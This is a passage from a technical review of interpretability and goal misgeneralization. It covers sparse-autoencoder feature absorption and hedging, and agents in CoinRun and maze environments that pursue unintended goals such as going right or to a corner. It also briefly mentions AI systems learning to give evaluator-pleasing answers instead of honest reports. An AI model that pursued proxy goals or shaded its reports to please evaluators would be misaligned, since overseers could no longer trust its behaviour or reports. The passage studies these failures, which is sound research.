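However, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score can fall as an autoencoder trains. It fell with 500 latents ablated, and for two of four autoencoders with 10 ablated. Chanin also tested the score on artificial states made from 16,384 known concepts, where a good autoencoder should recover the true directions. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an ideal autoencoder with 4,096 of those directions and their exact activities scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using the score to evaluate autoencoders.

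These failures weaken the case that Matryoshka autoencoders are better at separating gender from occupation, though those autoencoders also do well on other tests. The failures don't undermine the original SHIFT result, which is based on accuracy on real biographies after a person chose the latents.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) automated the review differently. They adapted autoencoders to text resembling the biographies and reported a 12.5% gain in worst-group accuracy. But they used labels from the balanced set to choose which latents to ablate, and SHIFT is meant to work without such labels.

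### Feature absorption

Even a careful reviewer can be misled, because a latent's most active examples may not reveal everything it does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes *feature absorption*, a problem that arises when one concept implies another. The word "née", for example, nearly always implies a woman. An autoencoder could use a "woman" latent and a "née" latent together, but it incurs a smaller penalty if the "née" latent also carries the "woman" direction and the "woman" latent stays inactive.

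Let w and n be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "woman" and "née", and suppose that n never occurs without w. The input is then w, w + n or neither. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders in which δ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

- The "woman" latent has activity (w − δn)·x and direction w.
- The "née" latent has activity n·x and direction n + δw.

When both concepts are present, the activities are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

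(1 − δ)w + (n + δw) = w + n.

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the activities sum to 2 − δ. Suppose "woman" occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with "née" in 5%. The average penalty (leaving out λ) is then 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 with full absorption. Many autoencoders, including those used for SHIFT, require directions of length 1. The "née" latent's activity must then rise to √2 at full absorption, so the penalty still falls, but only to 0.27.

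This calculation shows an incentive but doesn't prove that training will find such a solution. The researchers then trained small autoencoders on four artificial concepts with these probabilities. The autoencoder trained on independent concepts recovered all four perfectly, while the one trained on data where one concept implied another showed absorption.

Similarly, one latent in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually was on other words, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers removed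 the S direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. A latent may therefore matter even if its cosine similarity with the probe is near zero.

Absorption can also be partial. In another artificial example, the rarer concept appeared with the more common one 95% of the time instead of always. When both were present, the more common concept's latent had an activity of 0.67 instead of 1, so the rarer concept's latent must have supplied roughly the missing third. If "woman" and "nurse" were related this way in the autoencoder's training text, ablating the "woman" latent and keeping the "nurse" latent would leave about a third of the "woman" signal in the states of female nurses.

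### Feature hedging

A different kind of mixing occurs when an autoencoder has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two artificial concepts with perpendicular directions. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs. The second occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of those inputs. The latent should have represented only the first concept, but its cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. The researchers call this *feature hedging*.

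Hedging reduces the reconstruction error. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and the rule that activities can't be negative, the best single direction is the one along which the inputs vary most. Its angle θ from the first concept satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (variance of first − variance of second).

The variances are 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the covariance is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0375. This gives θ = 14° and cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.24 with the two concepts, a ratio close to the one in the experiment. The average squared error falls from 0.048 for a latent that represents only the first concept to 0.038 for the mixture.

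The formula also predicts the direction of mixing in the other experiments. When the concepts were independent, the latent represented only the first. When they tended not to occur together, it contained a negative amount of the second. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one.

This could affect SHIFT. Suppose a latent that looks like "woman" has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with "woman" and 0.24 with "nurse". For a female nurse with one unit of each signal, its activity is 0.97 + 0.24 = 1.21. Ablating it removes 1.21 × 0.97 = 1.17 units of "woman" and 1.21 × 0.24 = 0.29 units of "nurse". If the latent is inactive on a male nurse's biography, his "nurse" signal may stay intact. The ablation can then make female nurses harder to recognize than male ones, even if a reviewer correctly described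 the latent as mostly about women.

Changing the number of latents can't easily solve both absorption and hedging, because absorption tends to get worse as an autoencoder gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner groups act as narrow autoencoders. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell as the number of latents grew from 128 to 65,536 but never disappeared.

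### A mixture in the tool or in the model

In these artificial examples, the autoencoder clearly causes the mixing, because the researchers created the concepts separately. Nobody has a list of the separate concepts in a real language model. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge correlated concepts, in which case a latent that mixes them describes the model correctly. For instance, if Pythia-70M had learned a single direction for "female nurse" and nothing else about either concept, separate latents for "woman" and "nurse" would be wrong.

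Changing the autoencoder but not the language model can help show which of them causes a latent to mix concepts. *Feature Hedging* added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 and continued training it, along with an unextended copy for comparison. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and an existing latent for a more general kind of link lost part of the new latent's direction. The language model hadn't changed, so that part of the mixture came from the autoencoder having too few latents. A mixture that survives in much wider autoencoders is more likely to come from the model, though absorption can produce new mixtures as the width increases.

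The classifier trained on balanced biographies provides some evidence about whether the model merges occupation and gender. It used the same Pythia-70M states and reached 93.0% accuracy on occupation, while its predictions matched gender only 49.4% of the time. No linear classifier could have separated the two concepts if the model had merged them completely, but they may still overlap. If the model's "nurse" direction contains some of "woman", a classifier trained on balanced data can learn to compensate, while someone reading latents one at a time may see only a latent for nurses.

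This makes it risky to treat a latent's label as a full description. The state may still contain information about gender when a "woman" latent is inactive or has been ablated. After SHIFT without retraining, the classifier was still 8 points less accurate on male nurses and female professors than on the other two groups. Absorption could explain some of that gap, but so could gender information in the autoencoders' errors or in latents whose effects were too small for review. Setting latents to zero can also create states that the model would never produce naturally, which makes the effects of an ablation harder to interpret.

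### Deciding what is irrelevant

SHIFT depends on a person deciding what the classifier should use. This is partly an advantage, because when two cues predict the training labels equally well, the data can't show which one the designers intended, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Marks and colleagues argue that a cue is a problem when the designers didn't intend the classifier to use it, however well it predicts the labels.

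They also say that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the unwanted cue in advance. The biography experiment is a weak test of that claim, because the people who judged the latents had designed the dataset around gender. Gender is also unusually easy to spot in English biographies, where names and pronouns reveal it in almost every sentence. A stronger test would give the latents to reviewers who didn't know which shortcut to expect.

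Some latents would be hard to judge even with perfect descriptions. A latent for maternity wards is relevant to nursing but may also be more active in biographies of women. Keeping it might preserve part of the shortcut, but removing it might discard legitimate evidence about the job. Reviewers can also misidentify what a latent responds to. When Marks and colleagues asked people to describe latents, a common mistake was to name a topic, such as politics, and miss a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

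The method is less promising for the chest X-ray classifiers, because radiologists can't see which features of an image reveal a patient's race. An autoencoder might isolate those features in a few latents, but a reviewer looking at the images that most activate each latent would have no obvious reason to reject it.

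## CoinRun: an agent that goes right instead of to the coin

A classifier trained on the biographies could learn either occupation or gender, because the two always matched in training. Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent (a program that acts in an environment such as a video game) tries out actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's *policy* is the rule it learns for choosing actions. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may learn either, and nobody can tell which until the environment changes.

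*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

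*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent still acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible. It might get stuck or run into the first enemy, for example. In *reward misspecification*, the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores highly by doing it. CoinRun's reward was correct, since only the coin earned anything, and the agent scored poorly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together, when an agent learns from a flawed reward and then also generalizes badly.

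*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, adds the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new environment. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable if a little extra tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. If an agent can't recognize a coin in the middle of a level and would need long retraining to do so, they would call this a capability failure, while Langosco and colleagues would still call it goal misgeneralization.

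Both definitions rely on a judgment that the agent's behaviour is directed at some goal. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The first averages over possible goals R, and the second averages over fixed rules d that link each observation to an action. The weights η give the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two.

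The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old location, −log p (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it was 72 and 69, respectively. The method therefore separated a wrong goal from a loss of competence, but only on paths the researchers had constructed themselves. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence has to come from changing the levels.

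### How many coins an agent collects by accident

The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The variety of layouts prevented the agent from memorizing a sequence of moves. Collecting the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

The number of coins collected is a poor measure of the agent's goal, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. A script that only moved and jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.5% of levels where the coin had been moved. A normally trained agent collected it in 59.1%, and the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding hazards.

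Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that completely ignored the coin would still collect it. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, so it apparently didn't ignore the coin entirely, although it usually ran past it.

By contrast, DeepMind's replication suggests that its agents collected coins only by accident. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin fixed at the end of the level, then tested them with moved coins that were either visible or invisible. The average reward, based on ten training runs and 1,000 episodes for each, was nearly the same in both cases.

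The disagreement may come from the agents, since DeepMind's had a memory and a different training algorithm, or from the measurements. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin, whereas DeepMind's average reward also falls when an agent dies early. DeepMind's comparison is easier to interpret because it changes only whether the coin is visible. It still gives only an average, so the coin could have attracted the agent in some levels and put it off course in others. (DeepMind also published videos of its agent on a companion web page, *Goal Misgeneralization*, but describes them as cherry-picked.)

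### Moving the coin in 2% of training levels

To see how easily they could prevent the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing it in more levels reduced it further. A reader commenting on Koch and Langosco's earlier report, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), estimated that the first 2% reduced it by about two thirds.

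The difference in reward behind this change is tiny. Suppose that an agent that always goes right collects 59% of moved coins, as in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. If coins are moved in 2% of levels, it misses a coin because of its goal in only

0.02 × 0.41 = 0.008,

or 0.8%, of all training levels. For comparison, a CoinRun agent that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding RL Vision* failed about one level in 200 through ordinary mistakes. The cost of ignoring moved coins is therefore of the same order as the errors of a well-trained agent, yet it was enough to change what most of the training produced.

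Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. When the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though searching only the last fifth would have worked equally well in training.

Like Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing on chest X-rays, these experiments show what a training procedure tends to produce, not what the original agent's decisions depended on.

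### Two outputs from one network

The CoinRun network has two outputs. The *actor* gives the probability of each action, such as jumping or moving right. The *critic* estimates the value of the current situation, which is the reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with γ = 0.999.

During training, the critic helps to teach the actor. In simplified form, if an action takes the agent from situation s to s′ and earns reward r, training makes the action more likely when

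r + γV(s′) − V(s)

is positive, because things then turned out better than the critic had estimated. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimate. Both outputs read from the same shared layers.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. They also used the gradient to compute how strongly each pixel affected the value. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they note that the coin might still have had some effect.

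Another CoinRun network shows that an agent can encode coins and still run past them. Hilton and colleagues trained the network and found a direction in its internal state that responded to coins. The critic's estimate of the chance of success also jumped briefly from 95% to 98% when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, resembled a coin. Koch and Langosco later ran the same network on levels where the coin had been moved, and it got the coin only when it ran into it by accident.

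They also repeated the internal analysis on those levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no direction responded to coins independently of their surroundings. Some directions responded to coins together with buzzsaws, and others to coins together with coloured ground. This could mean that the network detected coins partly by their usual location, but Koch and Langosco considered the result inconclusive.

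In a comment on their report, Jacob Hilton gave reasons for caution. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position. Koch and Langosco had also chosen the most important directions using the new levels, so they could have missed a coin direction whose effect had only weakened. That weakening might have happened because the early layers detected the coin less strongly or because the later layers gave it less weight.

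Changing the network gives better evidence of use. Hilton and colleagues edited its weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels ending in a buzzsaw collision rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, so the agent had clearly been using the information they removed. Making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised the share to 32.20%. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the full effect, and the network must also have detected buzzsaws in other ways. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

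### The passable wall

Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" as a description of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the agent's goal is to go right or to reach the wall at the end, because both goals take it to the same place. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by letting the agent walk through the wall.

| Level | "Get the coin" | "Reach the wall" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
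| Training level | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Coin moved | Runs to the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Coin moved, wall passable | Runs to the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Continues through the wall |

The agent reached the passable wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had been moving toward the highest estimate, the agent would have stopped there or turned back. The actor had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to reaching the wall.

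The training levels help explain how the actor and critic could come to differ. The critic's estimate rises as the agent approaches the wall, which trains the actor to move right. The level ends at the coin, before the agent can get past the wall, so the critic's lower estimate for the far side never affects the actor's training.

A network can use a concept for one of its outputs but not for another. The wall strongly affected the critic's estimate but didn't make the actor stop, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Even if the critic had correctly learned to value the coin, the actor might not have collected it.

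The test is limited because the agent has not seen walls it can pass through before, and because ruling out "reach the wall" doesn't prove that "go right" is the only rule that fits. An agent that headed for the far edge of the map, for instance, would also go through the wall.

### Would the agent act differently if the coin were already secured?

So far, the agent's "goal" has meant a description that fits its behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test of whether an agent intended an outcome. An agent that chose one action over another intended to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intended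 the growth.

Suppose a CoinRun agent can run right or stand still. Running right gets it to both the coin and the end of the level. Each thing it pursues is worth 1 point to it.

| What the agent pursues | Run right | Stand still | Stand still, coin guaranteed | Stand still, coin and end guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The end of the level | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

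For the agent that pursues the coin, guaranteeing the coin makes standing still as good as running, so it intended to get the coin. For the agent that pursues the end of the level, the guarantee changes nothing. The agent that pursues both is the reason for a refinement in the full definition. Neither outcome alone makes standing still good enough, but the two together do. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes Y for which

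E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have caused it],

where π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative and U is the agent's utility. Every outcome in such a set is intended. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that lucky accidents don't count.

Nobody can read U directly from a trained network, so they also give a behavioural definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy while the outcomes stay fixed. The two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally however the environment changes and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

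Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to the CoinRun agents by considering a coin placed directly in front of the agent. The agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still runs to the end, so they conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that the full test requires checking every possible set of outcomes, which is infeasible. Without that check, the first result shows only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason to run right. The agent in the table that pursues both the coin and the end of the level would also keep running.

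Having a coin within reach also differs slightly from already having it. A closer test would give the agent the coin at the start and let the level continue. But the network that Langosco and colleagues trained chooses each action from a single image and has no memory, so it could respond to already having the coin only if the image showed that it did. In training, getting the coin always ended the level, so the agent never learned what to do afterwards.

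An agent can use coins without intending, in this sense, to collect them. For example, it could treat coins as landmarks for the end of the level, in which case moving a coin would change its route.

### Why the training rewards can't settle the goal

If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, rewarding the agent for getting the coin is the same as rewarding it for reaching the end. Adding more levels of the same kind won't distinguish the two goals.

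The problem doesn't depend on neural networks. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that learns to book flights from a person's past choices. It gives each flight the score

θ₁ × cost + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night,

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it searches for weights θ that explain the choices. The person's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant finds the weights (1, −5, 2). The first three rows show one of her past choices, and the last two are an invented new one.

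| Flight | Her score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

With either set of weights, the non-stop flight ranks first among the past options. For the new choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which is worse for her. Each of her past choices included only one non-stop flight, so they couldn't show what she would do when the number of stops was equal.

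When the training data fit several goals, the training method's tendencies determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. "Go right" is a simple rule for choosing actions, and the agents learned it consistently across repeated training runs.

### A formal result on ambiguous goals

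*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a general result about this problem. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, when it might instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept. But the underlying lemma applies to any pair of goals.

Let U be the goal that training rewards, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions available in training. The environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if the two goals have the same optimal policies under every condition in S. The goals *diverge substantially* if, in some condition, every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly on U. In CoinRun, S contains levels with the coin at the end, and moving the coin creates a condition where the goals diverge.

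The lemma assumes that the training method may produce any agent that acts optimally for U throughout S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof has three steps:

1. Take an agent that acts optimally for Ũ under all conditions, including new ones.
2. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also acts optimally for U throughout S, so the training method may produce it.
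3. Under the condition where the goals diverge, the agent does very badly on U while still acting optimally for Ũ, which is goal misgeneralization.

The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that any such agent may result. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption *indifference* and define it by what the developers know, so a method can count as indifferent even if it has a strong tendency that nobody has discovered. The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. It would not apply to a method that reliably favoured coins over positions, or to one that could inspect an agent's internal state and reject agents with the wrong goal.

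The definition of ambiguity is also strict. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels removes the ambiguity, because going right is then no longer optimal. But real agents are never perfectly optimal, and Langosco and colleagues still found some misgeneralization at 2%. An environment can distinguish two goals in principle and still give an imperfect agent little incentive to learn the right one.

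### Keeping both goals open

One response is to keep every goal that fits the training data and ask a person when those goals require different actions. Shah and colleagues discuss this strategy and warn that an agent can be too cautious if it acts only when all the goals require the same action. Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of the strategy in CoinRun with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI.

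The agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. ACE compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at a typical image for each candidate and chose the correct one, which takes one bit of information. That agent then trained for 100,000 more time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

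| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Normally trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The agent with human feedback sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, which could also reflect general skill gained from extra practice on the new levels. The paper's title says that the method solves goal misgeneralization, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The percentages don't show how many of those failures came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from dying or getting stuck. Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment to find out.

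## The maze agent: the cheese or the top-right corner

The CoinRun experiments left it unclear what the agent's network did with information about the coin. Researchers have learned more from another agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They trained several versions of this agent, always placing the cheese in a region at the top right of the maze but varying the region's size between versions. After training, they put the cheese anywhere in the maze.

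When the region was a single square, the agent ignored the moved cheese and went to the top-right corner. Agents trained with larger regions found the moved cheese more often, but still relied on location unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward in training.

As in CoinRun, an imperfect agent has little incentive to drop the wrong goal if pursuing it loses little reward in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose continually choosing mazes where the agent's *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and its own, is largest. A corner-seeking agent would then mostly get mazes where the cheese isn't in that corner. In their tests, methods based on this idea reduced misgeneralization compared with standard training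 but didn't always prevent it.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the version with a 5 × 5 region. During training, heading for the corner brought the mouse close to the cheese, but the mouse still had to find the right square, so the corner and the cheese were both useful guides.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and in most mazes the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a square called the *decision square*. A CoinRun agent can hit a moved coin by accident while running right, but a mouse heading for the corner won't come across cheese on the other branch.

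The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a model of the form

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b₁d₁ − b₂d₂ − b₃d₃)),

where d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. All three weights b were positive, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese. On mazes held back from the fitting, the model was right 82.4% of the time, which removes 38% of the errors of the constant guess.

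An agent that sought only the corner would rarely take the branch to the cheese, and one that sought only the cheese would rarely pass it by. If the agent chose between them at random, the layout of the maze wouldn't help to predict its choice. Mini and colleagues therefore conclude that it has two goals and that the context determines which one it follows. But the figures would also fit an agent that always seeks the cheese and heads for the corner only when it fails to recognize the cheese. In training the cheese was always near the corner, so such an agent might often fail to recognize it elsewhere.

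The model's accuracy depends most on d₁. Without it, accuracy drops to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other distances leaves it near 82%. d₃ is the most puzzling predictor, because walls force the mouse to follow the path, however close the cheese looks. The researchers suggest that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since d₂ and d₃ have a correlation of 0.89. In 13 versions of the agent, including this one, larger values of d₁ and d₂ always made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but larger d₃ did so in only nine.

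### The cheese-tracking channels

About halfway through the network, the agent's internal state consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called *channels*. Each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, they used activation patching to replace the channels' activations in one maze with those from a source maze, then checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

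The same-location transplant is the decisive control because two mazes differ in their walls as well as in the position of their cheese. If the 11 channels also encoded walls, a transplant could change the action by giving later layers the wrong layout. It could also change the action by creating a combination of channels that no real maze would produce. A transplant with the cheese in the same place can have both of these effects, but it leaves the cheese's position unchanged. The 11% therefore estimates the effect of everything except the cheese's position, and the other 29 percentage points are evidence that the agent uses that position.

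In the remaining 60% of cases, the channels may still have been working normally. The route to the new position may begin with the same step, and the agent often ignores cheese far from the corner anyway.

Another test gave a less clear result. The researchers compared the 11 cheese-tracking channels with 11 others chosen at random, averaging the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

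| Transplanted channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position could change. But 0.88 is 70% of 1.26, so most of their effect on this measure did not depend on where the cheese was. One reason may be that the routes to the cheese and the corner start with the same step from many squares, so the cheese's position often makes no difference. The researchers also took each channel from a different maze, so in the random condition the 11 channels may have pointed to 11 different places.

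### Redirecting the mouse

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, editing them should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one number in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers in the state alone. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited number. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze. The edit was less successful for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, where the agent is also less likely to pursue real cheese.

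To measure success, they calculated the probability that the mouse takes each step of the direct route to the target, then took the geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures make the edits look more reliable than they are. If every step has a probability of 0.647, the mouse completes a ten-step route without deviating 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 this rises to 2.6%. The mouse may still arrive after a pause or a detour, so these percentages understate how often it gets there.

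Moving the cheese itself to the target square worked better than any of the edits. The researchers conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find. If so, deleting the 11 channels wouldn't stop the agent from detecting cheese.

The gap may also arise because the edit's single large number is a crude copy of the pattern that real cheese produces, so the 11 channels may have a larger effect with real cheese than with the edit. Researchers could check this by recording the 11 channels' values with cheese on the target square, then copying those values into a run of the same maze without cheese. All the information that reaches later layers passes through the 128 channels, so any remaining gap would have to come from the other 117.

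### Locating the cheese and pursuing it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. Their tests directly support a weaker claim, that the channels carry the cheese's position to later layers, which use it to choose an action. An agent trained to avoid cheese would need the same information.

The researchers' steering experiments also fit this more modest claim. They computed a "cheese vector",

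v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese),

where h is the state with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting v as the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes. On the starting square, the subtraction is bound to remove the cheese, because h − v is exactly the state without it. The result is informative because it also held at decision squares further along. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that v encodes a place more than a general attraction to cheese. Adding v didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, as we might expect if v measured the strength of a goal.

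The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by opening a path further into the top right of the maze and recording how the state changed. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. The internal evidence for a corner goal is therefore weaker than the evidence that the agent uses the cheese's position.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, examines a layer closer to the output, where some channels seem to stand for directions. When the values in channel 73 are high, the mouse usually goes right. In mazes like those from training, right was also the way to the cheese at decision squares where these values were high. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of such cases, but this took it towards the cheese only a third of the time and towards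 the corner the rest of the time.

Channel 121 does the same for "up". In a test of 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's actions, but not that it is part of a goal to reach the top-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any signal for "up" might have helped.

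Other agents may not have separate channels for each goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, and then a gem. Its network uses the same channels for all four objects, with different levels of activity. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer changed the agent's usual first target from the blue key (93% of runs) to the green one (94%). The researchers caution that even a reliable edit like this may not work through the mechanism that normally selects the target.

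### Colour or shape

Colour can also coincide with a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way), so it seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

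Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less tidy explanation after training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agent receives each image as three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either of those grids. On a black background, the objects appear in them as follows:

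| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid will choose a yellow gem over a red line because the red line doesn't appear in that grid. If the choice is between the yellow gem and a green line, the agent can detect both, so it may choose the line for its shape. It then seems to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, even though it uses the same rule in both.

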